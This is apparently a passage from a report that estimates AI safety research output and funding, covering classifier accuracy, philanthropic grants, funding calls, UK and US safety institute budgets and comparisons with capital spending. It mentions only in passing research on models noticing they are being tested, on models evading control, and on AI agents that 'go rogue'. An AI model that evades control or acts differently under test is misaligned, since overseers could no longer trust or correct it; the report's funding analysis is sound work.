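With an observed share of 4.54%, a false-positive rate of 3% and recall of 80%, the corrected share is (4.54 − 3) / (80 − 3), or 2%. If the researcher assumed a false-positive rate of 1% instead, the corrected share would be 4.5%. The correction therefore depends on a good estimate of the false-positive rate, and when safety work is rare, small errors in that estimate change the result a lot.

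False positives also make growth look smaller. If the true share rose twelvefold, from 0.5% to 6%, a classifier with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would show only a fourfold rise, from 1.4% to 5.7%. This may be why Silva and Oduro's first stage showed slower growth than their final count.

### How well the classifiers did

In ETO's test, about 73% of the articles its classifier labeled as safety research were labeled correctly. At that rate, about 41,000 of the newer edition's 56,000 safety articles are correctly labeled and 15,000 are not. Those 15,000 equal only about 0.8% of the roughly 1.8 million other AI articles. If the test sample contained proportionally more safety research than the full collection, the share of correct safety labels in the full collection would be lower than 73%.

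The 3% share could still be about right, because missed articles offset wrongly included ones. If recall were 73%, the errors would cancel exactly. At 60% recall, the true number would be about 68,000, or 3.7% of AI articles, and at 80% it would be about 51,000, or 2.8%. A total can be accurate even when many individual labels are wrong, but the errors would still matter to anyone using those labels to find safety researchers.

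Errors in the denominator, the total number of AI articles, seem less important. The method behind ETO's AI labels had 83% precision and 85% recall in its original tests, so the total would be only about 2% too high.

Silva and Oduro checked their labels by running a second language model on a sample. The two models agreed on 98% of first-stage decisions about whether to keep or drop a paper. At the second stage, they agreed on 85% of decisions about whether safety or ethics was central enough for a paper to count.

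That 85% is less impressive than it sounds, because models that keep most papers will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Silva and Oduro report a kappa of 0.46, usually considered moderate. This implies that chance agreement was about 72% and that the second model would have kept roughly 90% of papers, compared with 77% for the model they used. If it had kept 90% of the 3,172 safety candidates, the final count would have been about 2,850 instead of 2,182, and safety's share would have been 4.1% instead of 3.1%.

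Some evidence supports the lower count. Kappa can understate agreement when one answer is much more common than the other, and an alternative measure gave 0.79. One author also reviewed 34 disagreements from this stage and sided with the original model in 29. An outside reviewer would have been more convincing, especially because the disagreements are about how central a topic is, which is a matter of judgment.

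Roytburg and Miller's tests have more serious problems. Their keywords found 68 of 75 known safety papers (91% recall), but those papers came from the surveys that had supplied the keywords, so recall among ordinary conference papers is probably lower.

The safety keywords also had a reported false-positive rate of 41%, which can't be true of the whole collection. Only 12.8% of the NeurIPS papers contained any of the safety or ethics keywords, and putting these figures into the rearranged formula gives a true safety share of about −58%. Either the test papers were unlike the rest of the collection, or the reported rate measures something else.

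Two people labelled the same 120 papers to test the team's second filter, a language model. They agreed on 111 of them, a rate of 0.925. The reported kappa is also 0.925, so it appears to be plain agreement with no correction for chance. If both had kept half the papers, kappa would be 0.85, which is still good. However, every paper in the test had already passed the keyword search, so the test can't measure how many relevant papers that search missed.

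Missed safety papers are hard to count because they are scattered among far more irrelevant ones. Silva and Oduro's first stage put about 61,000 papers in the reliability and general classes. If 1% of those were really about safety, the count would be missing about 610 papers, more than a quarter of its present size. Silva and Oduro checked 200 papers from these classes, and at a 1% rate that sample would contain about two missed papers.

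A better check would take one random sample from the papers labelled safety and another from those labelled something else. The corrected total is then:

true safety papers = labelled papers × precision + other papers × miss rate

If the miss rate were around 1%, a sample of about 1,500 of the other papers would measure it to within half a percentage point. Reading the titles and abstracts would take about 25 hours, at a minute per paper.

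## Philanthropic grants and calls for evaluation proposals

Foundations and wealthy donors gave roughly $570 million to AI safety in 2025 and may give about three times as much in 2026, according to a list of 13 funders. Giving has clearly grown fast, but both totals are rough because they mix money that funders hope to give, have promised and have already paid. It is even harder to tell how much of the money pays for evaluations. One funder, for example, asked for capability benchmarks in a $25 million test-building programme meant to help people prepare for AI risks.

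### From announcement to spending

A philanthropic funder usually announces a sum, awards grants to particular recipients and pays them, often in instalments, and the recipients then spend the money. A tally can count the money at any of these four stages, and the totals for a given year rarely match.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, aims to give more than $1 billion in a year across all its programmes, which include medical research. By late September 2026 it had announced commitments of $815 million, approved grant agreements for over $750 million and paid out nearly $200 million, according to a press report cited in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The foundation counts approved agreements towards its goal, so it could reach $1 billion after paying out only a fraction of that amount.

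Many awards cover several years. In September 2025 Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) awarded $28.7 million over three years to FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, according to a copy of the grant record on Longterm Wiki (2026). That is about $9.6 million a year if FAR.AI spreads the money evenly.

Some grants are withdrawn before they are paid, and others have to be returned. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose longest-standing donor is Jaan Tallinn, published its recommended grants on 30 September 2026 and withdrew one of them three days later because of the recipient's public statements. The FTX Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety in the first eight months of 2022. FTX, the company behind it, went bankrupt that November, and recipients had to return many of the later grants.

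### The 2026 list of funders

Manifund runs a public platform for funding projects and is itself on the list. It compiled the figures below from funders' websites, job adverts and private communications, and last updated them on 1 November 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | What the 2026 figure describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Expected commitments |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate |
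| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | A target from a recruitment page that Longview has since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | An upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | – | $100M | Money it plans to "mobilize" |
| SFF | $35M | $64M | Recommended grants from its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Expected grants from its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | Private information |
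| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Manifund's estimate |
| Four smaller funders | $7M | $33M | Mostly projections from grants or pledges so far |
| Total | $566M | $1.85B | |

Coefficient accounts for nearly three quarters of the 2025 total and just over half of the 2026 total, so its figures matter most. The $409 million is the sum of the 2025 grants it has published for two funds, one for AI ($324 million in 189 grants) and one for global catastrophic risks ($85 million in 43 grants). Some of the catastrophic risks fund's grants may have little to do with AI.

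Coefficient Giving itself gives two smaller figures for 2025. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, which includes training new researchers. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $157 million for technical safety alone. The figures don't conflict, because they cover different sets of grants. However, the letter also mentions more than 200 technical safety grants, which is more than the published list shows for the entire AI fund, so the list is probably incomplete.

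The gap is much larger for 2026. Coefficient Giving reports that it committed $352 million in August alone, but in autumn the published lists totalled only $287 million for the year so far. Manifund noticed that the lists lacked a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and more than $70 million for Redwood Research. Recent totals from the public database are therefore far too low, and would suggest that Coefficient's giving was falling.

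The forecast of $1 billion has better support than most of the others, although Coefficient was slow to adopt it. In March 2026 its CEO warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. By May, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of its AI teams, expected it to direct about $1 billion from its main donor to AI grants (*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, 2026). In September Coefficient said it was on track to commit more than $1 billion.

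Coefficient's own totals are the best evidence of growth because it used the same categories every year. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Some of this growth may come from longer grants. The 2026 commitments include the two-year Redwood grant and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. If the average grant length rose from one year to two, commitments could double without recipients spending more each year.

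Staff shortages may also delay giving. Muehlhauser says that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over several years, but that few people can find and vet projects. He says that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year. His post was a job advert, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. Still, the possible delay is a good reason not to count donors' stated ambitions as funding.

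A summer edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated that Longview, which mainly advises large donors, would direct $350 million in 2026. The total on Longview's website had risen by $177 million, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, and Manifund doubled that increase to cover the full year. This assumes that the whole increase came from new grants and that the second half of the year would match the first. The total could also have risen because somebody updated it late or started counting more kinds of grant. Manifund now uses the $200 million target instead, which would be too low if Longview did direct $177 million by June.

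The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is the least reliable of the large figures. Manifund extrapolated it from the foundation's statement in June that it was finalising over $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", with more to come. That programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models, and by November the foundation had not published a list of the grants. Without this figure, the 2026 total would be $1.6 billion.

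Some of the money appears in two rows. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, is passing at least $2 million to Lightcone Commons. Manifund counts this money both in Lightcone's $45 million and in the figure for the closed fund's successor. Coefficient's grants also support BlueDot Impact, one of the four smaller funders, which makes grants of its own. Manifund thinks such overlaps hardly affect the overall picture. Even if every dollar from the funders below SFF in the table were a duplicate, the 2026 total would fall by only about 7%.

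Earlier totals were much smaller. Published estimates put AI safety spending at about $9 million in 2017 and $40 million in 2019, though the 2019 figure covered only donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the money available. An overview of the field updated in January 2025 put Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants at $46 million for 2023 and SFF's at $30 million. It also estimated that safety teams at four companies cost $32 million a year, by multiplying guesses at their size by typical pay and roughly doubling the result to cover other costs. Manifund's list doesn't include company safety teams, so comparing its total with the overview's would understate the growth in grants.

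### Calls for proposals

A funding call is a funder's public invitation to propose projects on a stated subject, usually with an announced sum. Each call describes the work that qualifies, so calls are the easiest way to see what funders want from evaluation research.

| Call | Opened | Subject | Announced sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund (Frontier Model Forum) | October 2023 | Mainly evaluations and attempts to make models misbehave | Over $10M | Most of it paid out in 2024 and 2025 |
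| Open Philanthropy, agent benchmarks | November 2023 | Tests of what AI agents can do | – | $25M in grants by July 2024 |
| Open Philanthropy, effects of language models | November 2023 | Studies and forecasts | – | $2M in grants by May 2024 |
| OpenAI, fast grants | December 2023 | Technical safety research | $10M | – |
| Open Philanthropy, technical safety | Early 2025 | 21 research areas | About $40M | Part of $157M in 2025 |
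| Open Philanthropy, capability evaluations | Early 2025 | Benchmarks, evaluation methods, outside access to models | – | – |
| Schmidt Sciences and partners, multi-agent safety | 2026 | Safety of AI systems that interact | Up to $10M | No awards announced by November 2026 |
| Mercor AI Safety Fund | September 2026 | Several safety topics, including whether models notice that they are in a test | $5M | – |

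Other efforts to get new tests built include the Center for AI Safety's SafeBench prize and Anthropic's 2024 call for third-party evaluations.

Announced sums are a poor guide to what funders give. Open Philanthropy's technical safety call offered roughly $40 million, with more available depending on proposal quality, according to Longterm Wiki. The foundation's technical safety grants then rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, an increase its CEO partly credits to the call. SFF estimated that its main 2026 round would distribute $14–28 million, but it recommended $63 million.

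Other calls have moved slowly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set up its fund in October 2023 and was still naming new recipients in December 2025. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, closed three safety calls between May and August 2026. It was due to decide on two of them that summer, but Manifund found no announced recipients for any of the three by November. The multi-agent call's $10 million would therefore already appear in a tally of announcements but not in a tally of awards.

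Five organisations, including Google DeepMind and a British government research agency, are jointly funding the $10 million multi-agent call. If each mentioned the $10 million in its annual review, someone adding up the figures could count $50 million.

Academic grants can be small. Schmidt's earlier safety programme gave $10 million to 27 projects, an average of about $370,000. According to Ohio State University's *Event Recap*, the funder has also awarded $500,000 to three researchers there for AI safety research, and $92,364 to a colleague for work on the safety of language models while they are in use. Coefficient's grant to Resolution is 16 times the size of Schmidt's $10 million programme, so a count of grants would be a poor guide to where most of the money goes.

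Gifts in kind are also hard to count. In October 2026 Nvidia committed computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. If the full amount were counted in 2026, it would equal the OpenAI Foundation's row for that year, but spread over five years it is $50 million a year. Nvidia sells the chips, so providing them may cost the company much less than the stated value.

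Nobody can calculate a reliable annual total for evaluation funding from these calls. The agent-benchmark call has a definite sum and purpose, but the AI Safety Fund mixes evaluations with other work, and the call on capability evaluations has no comparable total. Funders also make many evaluation grants outside any call, such as the renewal for Epoch AI, which pays for benchmarking, data collection and research on the economics of AI.

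### When safety money pays for capability benchmarks

The 2023 call for agent benchmarks is the clearest example of the sorting problem. Open Philanthropy wanted to know how close AI agents were to doing important real-world tasks. An agent here is a language model connected to a program that lets it act, such as by using a web browser, and shows it the results.

The foundation wanted tasks that resemble real professional work. The hardest should take a human expert at least a few hours, and success at them should obviously matter to the economy or to safety. Scores should rise gradually as models improve, for example through partial credit, so that people can see dangerous abilities coming. A benchmark with all these qualities would be an excellent capability benchmark.

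In its call for proposals, Coefficient Giving ruled out tests of whether agents refuse harmful requests and tests of alignment, values, ethics or fairness. It wanted to measure how well agents perform "when they don't refuse the request". It gave HarmBench as an example of a project that would not qualify, although Stanford HAI uses HarmBench as one of its nine responsible-AI benchmarks.

Under this plan, Princeton University received $1,045,620 for a software engineering benchmark, and Carnegie Mellon University received $547,452 for a benchmark of web-based tasks done by software engineers, managers and accountants. Critics pointed out that the professors leading both projects also develop agents, and that one had co-founded a company that builds them. The foundation had excluded proposals whose main aim was a better agent, but a team often has to build a fairly good agent to find out what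 current models can do.

Ajeya Cotra, who led Open Philanthropy's call, acknowledged in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (2023) that the benchmarks might speed up AI development by revealing commercial uses and attracting investment, or by helping researchers improve their designs faster. She asked about 30 safety researchers whether to go ahead, and concluded that the benefits outweighed the harm.

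She mainly argued that sensible policy depends on knowing what AI systems will soon be able to do. Experts disagreed about whether agents would replace professionals, help to kill thousands of people or greatly accelerate AI research within a few years, and existing benchmarks could not settle the disagreement. A foundation staff member later added that alarming results can persuade companies and governments to adopt safeguards. The opposing view is that measuring a danger doesn't reduce it.

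The foundation's record for 2024 depends heavily on how one classifies these grants. That autumn, a reader of its grants database found $28 million for technical safety and classified 68% of it (about $19 million) as evaluations and benchmarks, mostly from this call, which left about $9 million for other technical safety work. The reader sorted most grants by title alone, and the database was incomplete, since Coefficient later put the year's total at $46 million.

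The missing $18 million may have funded evaluations or other work. Evaluations received about 41% of the full $46 million if none of the missing money went to them, and about 80% if all of it did. Counting evaluations as capability work would therefore reduce the foundation's technical safety grants for 2024 from $46 million to between $9 million and $27 million.

It makes sense to classify the money by its purpose and the benchmark by what it measures. Open Philanthropy paid for these projects to reduce risks, so the grants belong in a total of safety spending, preferably on a separate line. A test of software engineering still belongs among the capability benchmarks. These labels are consistent, but they can put a grant and the benchmark it funded in different categories. Dividing total safety funding by the number of safety benchmarks would therefore include the cost of the Princeton project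 but leave out the benchmark it produced.

Open Philanthropy's later call on capability evaluations, *Request for Proposals*, was closer to safety work than its 2023 call. It required new benchmarks to be relevant to global catastrophic risk, whereas the 2023 call had also welcomed tests of ordinary professional work. The later call also covered the science of evaluation and infrastructure that gives third parties better access to models. A project on access might make dozens of existing tests more useful without adding a new one to any catalogue.

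Coefficient's $68 million renewal of its support for Epoch AI is worth nearly $23 million a year, almost as much as the whole 2023 call. Coefficient includes the grant in its AI safety portfolio, although Epoch's benchmarking mostly tracks capabilities. This is reasonable for a funder that wants early warning of dangerous systems, but a reader who takes "AI safety funding" to mean work on making models safer will overestimate how much of that work the portfolio funds.

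### Counting the same money more than once

The Alignment Project is a fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute for research on making AI systems act as people intend. In February 2026, it had over £27 million available, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Other backers included Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia.

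Suppose somebody builds a tally from each organisation's own announcements. They enter £27 million for the Alignment Project and £5.6 million for OpenAI, which makes £32.6 million, about 21% too much. Every other backer that reports its contribution adds to the error. If they all do, the tally becomes

27 + (27 − G) = 54 − G

where G is the part, in millions of pounds, that the institute paid from its own budget. If G were £10 million, for example, the tally would show £44 million for a £27 million fund. No breakdown by funder is public apart from OpenAI's share, so a careful reader can't simply subtract the duplicates.

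The risk of double counting grows when money passes through more organizations. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund pools money from several donors. If one donor gave the fund £1 million, the fund passed it to the Alignment Project, and the Alignment Project awarded it to a university, all four could record the same £1 million. It would also be easy to double-count money by adding the Alignment Project to Manifund's list as a fourteenth funder, since the list already includes Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund.

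It is also unclear whether the £27 million covers only the first round of grants or the second as well. The department says the money is backing some 60 projects, which would mean about £450,000 each. But it also says these 60 received the first grants and a second round was due that summer. If the £27 million has to cover both rounds, the first projects received less than £450,000 on average.

Press coverage can omit the details needed to avoid these mistakes. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* gives the total but not OpenAI's share. It also describes the £27 million as funding for the institute's work, so a reader might add it to the institute's budget, even though the grants go to outside researchers.

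*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists commitments that FAR.AI received during 2025 from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the AI Safety Fund and a Georgetown University research centre. Coefficient's $28.7 million must make up most of that sum. Adding the funder's announcement to the recipient's would therefore give nearly $59 million, almost twice the true amount.

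To avoid double counting, a tally has to record money at only one point in the chain from donor to researcher. Counting it when researchers receive it works well for FAR.AI but misses recipients that don't publish their income, while counting it when the original donor gives it misses anonymous gifts. The January 2025 overview instead subtracted known transfers. It removed Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund, which had supplied about 40% of that fund's income in 2022, before adding the two funders together.

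## Budgets of government AI safety institutes

A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and funds or conducts research on their risks, whatever its current name. The UK government planned to spend £66 million on its AI Security Institute in 2025/26, roughly nine times the $10 million a year that the US government gives the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The UK figure could rise to about £100 million a year after the October 2026 Budget, depending on how the government spreads the new money.

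### What the money buys

An institute's main costs are staff, computing power, building and running tests, and grants to outside researchers. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. If each technical employee cost £150,000 a year including overheads, which is a guess, 100 of them would cost £15 million, less than a quarter of the institute's £66 million budget. Even twice that would leave more than half the budget for everything else.

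Pay is a particular problem in the US. Michael Kratsios, the White House's senior science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more at private companies, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. If CAISI had to raise salaries to compete, a budget increase would pay for fewer extra testers than it would at current salaries.

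The British institute says it can "mobilize" over £15 million in grants. That may include other funders' money, as in the Alignment Project, so subtracting £15 million from the institute's budget wouldn't reliably show what it spends on its own work. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million programme at the institute with a limit of £200,000 per project, enough for at least 25 projects.

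An institute also uses resources that don't appear in its budget. AI companies let the British institute test leading models before release, and it has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. If those facilities last five years and the institute uses 5% of them, its use would be worth £15 million a year. The actual amount could be much smaller, and some of the cost might come out of the £66 million.

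Model credits from companies can exceed government funding. The UK's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from the AI Security Institute, will get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The credits' stated value, like that of Nvidia's gift of computing power, probably exceeds their cost to the companies, but they would still let the lab use AI models far more than one would expect from its public budget.

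### The UK's three figures

The £66 million, the £240 million of 2025 and the £120 million of October 2026 are easy to confuse. The first two come from the same official table. In its research and development plans, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) allotted the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four financial years, ending in March 2030. Those four years total £240 million, which excludes the £66 million.

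The 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years, gave the institute £240 million. This cut its yearly funding by 9%, although it sounded like a large increase when the government announced it. DSIT described the sum as enough "to maintain current operations". The institute's website gives its funding as £66 million "per financial year", which matches the plan only for 2025/26.

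HM Treasury called the £120 million "additional" but gave no years for it, although in the same announcement it specified three years for £23 million going to another body, the AI Economics Institute. The trade association techUK also described the Budget's AI security funding as new money in *Budget Bytes* (2026). The £120 million therefore probably comes on top of the £240 million, although a revised version of DSIT's table would be better evidence.

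Dividing the £120 million by the number of years it covers and adding the result to the £60 million a year gives a yearly series. The table shows two possibilities, in millions of pounds.

| Financial year | 2025 plan | New money spread over three years | New money spread over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| 2026/27 | 60 | 60 | 90 |
| 2027/28 | 60 | 100 | 90 |
| 2028/29 | 60 | 100 | 90 |
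| 2029/30 | 60 | 100 | 90 |
| Total from 2026/27 | 240 | 360 | 360 |

The three-year version seems more likely because 2026/27 was already more than half over when the Chancellor presented the Budget. It would raise the institute's budget to about one and a half times its 2025/26 level. If the government spends the full £120 million by March 2030, the institute's budget will average £90 million a year from 2026/27, regardless of how the money is split between years. If the £120 million covers a longer period, the average will be lower.

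All of these are planned sums. DSIT warns that its figures are a guide and may differ from what it spends, partly because it can move money between years and programmes. Its table covers only research and development budgets, so it excludes any other spending on the institute.

In July 2026 a government spokesperson told Parliament that the institute would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly. Later figures may therefore appear outside DSIT's accounts, and anyone who checks only those accounts might wrongly conclude that the institute has lost its funding.

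### The US figure and the proposals to raise it

CAISI received $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024 through 2026. Its fiscal 2027 budget was still unsettled in mid-November 2026, six weeks into that fiscal year. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), the bill that would fund CAISI's parent department, was still a committee draft.

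A separate bill, H.R. 9363, would make CAISI permanent by law. The House science committee approved it in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a funding law and could choose a smaller sum.

The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100 million a year. He proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported it. Neither the $20 million nor the $100 million belongs in a count of current spending.

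The White House has proposed cutting $993 million from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which contains CAISI, according to FedScoop's *White House sets $75.7B topline IT budget for fiscal 2027*. The proposal is weak evidence about CAISI's own budget, because the cut is about 99 times that budget and mainly targets other programmes, and Congress has largely ignored earlier proposals to cut NIST. Kratsios told the House committee that CAISI could use more resources.

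### The budgets side by side

The dollar figures for the UK use a rate of $1.34 to the pound, roughly the rate in late October 2026.

| Institute | Currency and sum | Period | Yearly equivalent | In dollars a year | Planned or spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66M | 2025/26 | £66M | $88M | Planned |
| UK AI Security Institute | £240M | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60M | $80M | Planned |
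| UK AI Security Institute, addition | £120M | Not stated | £40M over three years, or £30M over four | $54M or $40M | Planned |
| US CAISI | $10M | Fiscal 2026 | $10M | $10M | Received; amount spent unknown |
| US CAISI | – | Fiscal 2027 | Unknown | Unknown | Not settled by mid-November 2026 |
| Canada, EU AI Office, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, India, Australia | Not checked | Not checked | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

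Official figures may exist for the seven bodies in the last row, so counting their budgets as zero or treating the table's total as world spending would be wrong.

### How the same budgets produce different numbers

Mint's *AI oversight* says the British institute got £240 million in 2025 and also has an annual budget of about £66 million. The £240 million was promised in 2025 for later years. Adding the two figures would overstate the 2025 budget as £306 million, more than four times the planned figure.

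Currency conversion also makes budgets harder to compare. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts the additional £120 million to $161 million, while The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts it to S$205.2 million. A reader who missed the "S" would think the two reports described different sums. Exchange rates also change. At $1.25 to the pound, the £66 million budget would be worth about $83 million instead of $88 million, even though the institute could pay the same number of British salaries.

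Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding. At $1.34 to the pound, even the lower budget of £60 million is about eight times CAISI's $10 million. Transformer may have divided 60 by 10 without converting the pounds to dollars, or it could have used a higher figure for CAISI.

The institutes' duties also differ. CAISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests models and also sets standards. The EU's AI Office helps enforce the EU's AI law, so even an official budget for the whole office would overstate what it spends on testing. The British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, but its research still includes alignment, human oversight of AI, and whether models could evade control. Most of its work would count as safety under the narrow definition.

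"AI security" in the October Budget covers much more than the institute. techUK puts the total at £415 million: £165 million for biosecurity, £120 million for the institute, £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" and £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in computer systems. Much of this money pays for using AI to detect diseases or stop hackers, rather than for research on making AI systems safe. Counting all £415 million as AI safety funding would make the increase about three and a half times the institute's £120 million.

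A count limited to the institute can also leave out relevant funding. Professional Security (2026) reports that the Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents where AI agents go rogue. The unit's work looks closer to safety than the disease surveillance does, but its funding is in neither the institute's budget nor techUK's list.

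### How much goes to evaluations

DSIT's plan doesn't separate evaluations from the rest of the British institute's budget, and the reported $10 million for CAISI is also a single total. The British institute's research areas include testing how much models can help with cyberattacks and how well their safeguards work, but also alignment and making society more resilient, and much of the research in those last two areas isn't evaluation. Counting the full £66 million as evaluation funding would therefore overstate spending on evaluations.

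The institute's budget divided by the number of models tested isn't a meaningful cost per model. The £66 million budget covers one year and pays for much besides testing, while the count of more than 30 advanced models in DSIT's annual report (2026) appears to be a total since the institute began. The models may also have received very different amounts of attention, which an average of £2.2 million per model would hide.

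According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. The British institute's larger budget may explain part of the difference, since it has more than three times as many staff. But CAISI's work would be hard to see even if it had plenty of money, because the companies decide what goes into their reports and the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its own model assessments in June 2026.

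### Compared with the same government's AI spending

Comparing an institute's budget with its own government's spending on AI programmes, rather than with companies' capital expenditure, shows something about ministers' priorities, because ministers can move public money from one programme to another.

The British institute's £240 million is part of £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Highways Magazine reports that the £2 billion covers the same four years as the institute's funding, 2026/27 to 2029/30, so the institute's share is 12%.

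| Total | Total sum | Institute's part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Opportunities Action Plan | £2bn | £240M | 12% |
| October 2026 AI package | Over £700M | £120M | About 17% |
| Both, if they don't overlap | About £2.7bn | £360M | About 13% |
| All DSIT research and development, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £58.5bn | £240M | 0.4% |

The October package barely changed the institute's share of announced AI funding, because other AI programmes also received more. If all £415 million of AI security funding counted as safety, the combined share would rise from 13% to about 24%. The share therefore depends more on how safety is defined than on the extra £120 million.

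The 0.4% figure is much less useful because most of DSIT's research budget goes to universities, space, the weather service and other areas unrelated to AI. It is closer to safety's share of all science funding than to its share of AI research funding.

The £2 billion also pays for AI courses, scholarships and better technology in public services, so it doesn't measure capability spending alone. The Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies and was due to receive up to £500 million, is a closer match. If the unit gets the full amount, the institute's £240 million comes to 48p for safety for every £1 invested in AI companies. The October Budget added £140 million for Sovereign AI, which would lower the figure to about 38p. However, HM Treasury says that some of the new money will buy solutions for AI security and assurance, so it can't be cleanly divided between safety and development.

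In 2026 the UK government presented a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund as part of a "record package" for AI and quantum technology. This is almost certainly the same £500 million it had already promised to the Sovereign AI Unit, so counting both announcements would double the apparent spending on British AI companies and halve the institute's size relative to it.

The ratio is lower for computing infrastructure. Pinsent Masons reports that the 2025 Spending Review set aside up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, about three times the institute's four-year total. Scientists in many fields will use the machine, possibly including safety researchers, so only part of its cost supports AI development.

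Britain's main research funder, UKRI, plans to spend another £1.6 billion on AI by the end of the decade, according to techUK's *First-ever AI Strategy for UKRI marks bold plan to make AI deliver*. If none of that money is already counted in the £2 billion action plan, the institute's £240 million is about 7% of the combined £3.6 billion. But one of UKRI's six priorities is "responsible and trustworthy AI", so the government probably spends a larger share on safety than that.

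The US comparison is cruder. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports a pledge 500 times CAISI's annual budget. CAISI would get $2 for every $1,000 spent on AI in science if the $5 billion were for a single year, and $10 if it covered five years. Raising CAISI's budget to the $100 million that Obernolte suggested would increase those figures to $20 and $100. Much of the science money would presumably pay for using AI in subjects such as chemistry or medicine, so it isn't a measure of capability spending either.

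## Comparing safety money with capability spending

Donors and two government institutes together put about $0.66 billion into AI safety in 2025. For each of those dollars, four technology companies spent $620 on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets, and running a single AI developer, Anthropic, cost $19. Published ratios differ mostly because they compare safety funding with different spending figures.

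The $0.66 billion consists of $566 million from the 13 philanthropic funders, £66 million (about $88 million) planned for the UK's AI Security Institute, and $10 million for CAISI. It excludes other countries' institutes, many ordinary academic grants, and what developers spend on their own safety work.

### What the comparison figures contain

Capital expenditure, the money a company spends on long-lived assets, is a popular comparison because large companies report it every quarter. Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon spent $410 billion in 2025 and were expected to spend more than $670 billion in 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal tally in Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* (2026). Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026) gives a Bloomberg estimate for 2026, made after the same earnings reports, of as much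 as $725 billion. The two estimates may differ only because companies give their plans as ranges (Meta's was $125–145 billion) and each estimate adds up different ends of those ranges.

By the end of September the four had spent $496.7 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish news report. They expected to spend another $232 billion by December, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026), which would bring the year's total to about $729 billion.

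Much of this money pays for cloud services that have little to do with making AI models more capable, such as the Amazon servers where a bank keeps its accounts. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Some of that computing power went to answering customers' questions rather than improving models.

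Private investment in AI companies measures money received rather than money spent. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026), citing the company's prospectus, reports that by June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Counting the $141.1 billion as capability spending would mean counting mostly money in the bank. Adding private investment to capital expenditure would also count some money twice, because developers use part of what they raise to rent the large companies' data centres.

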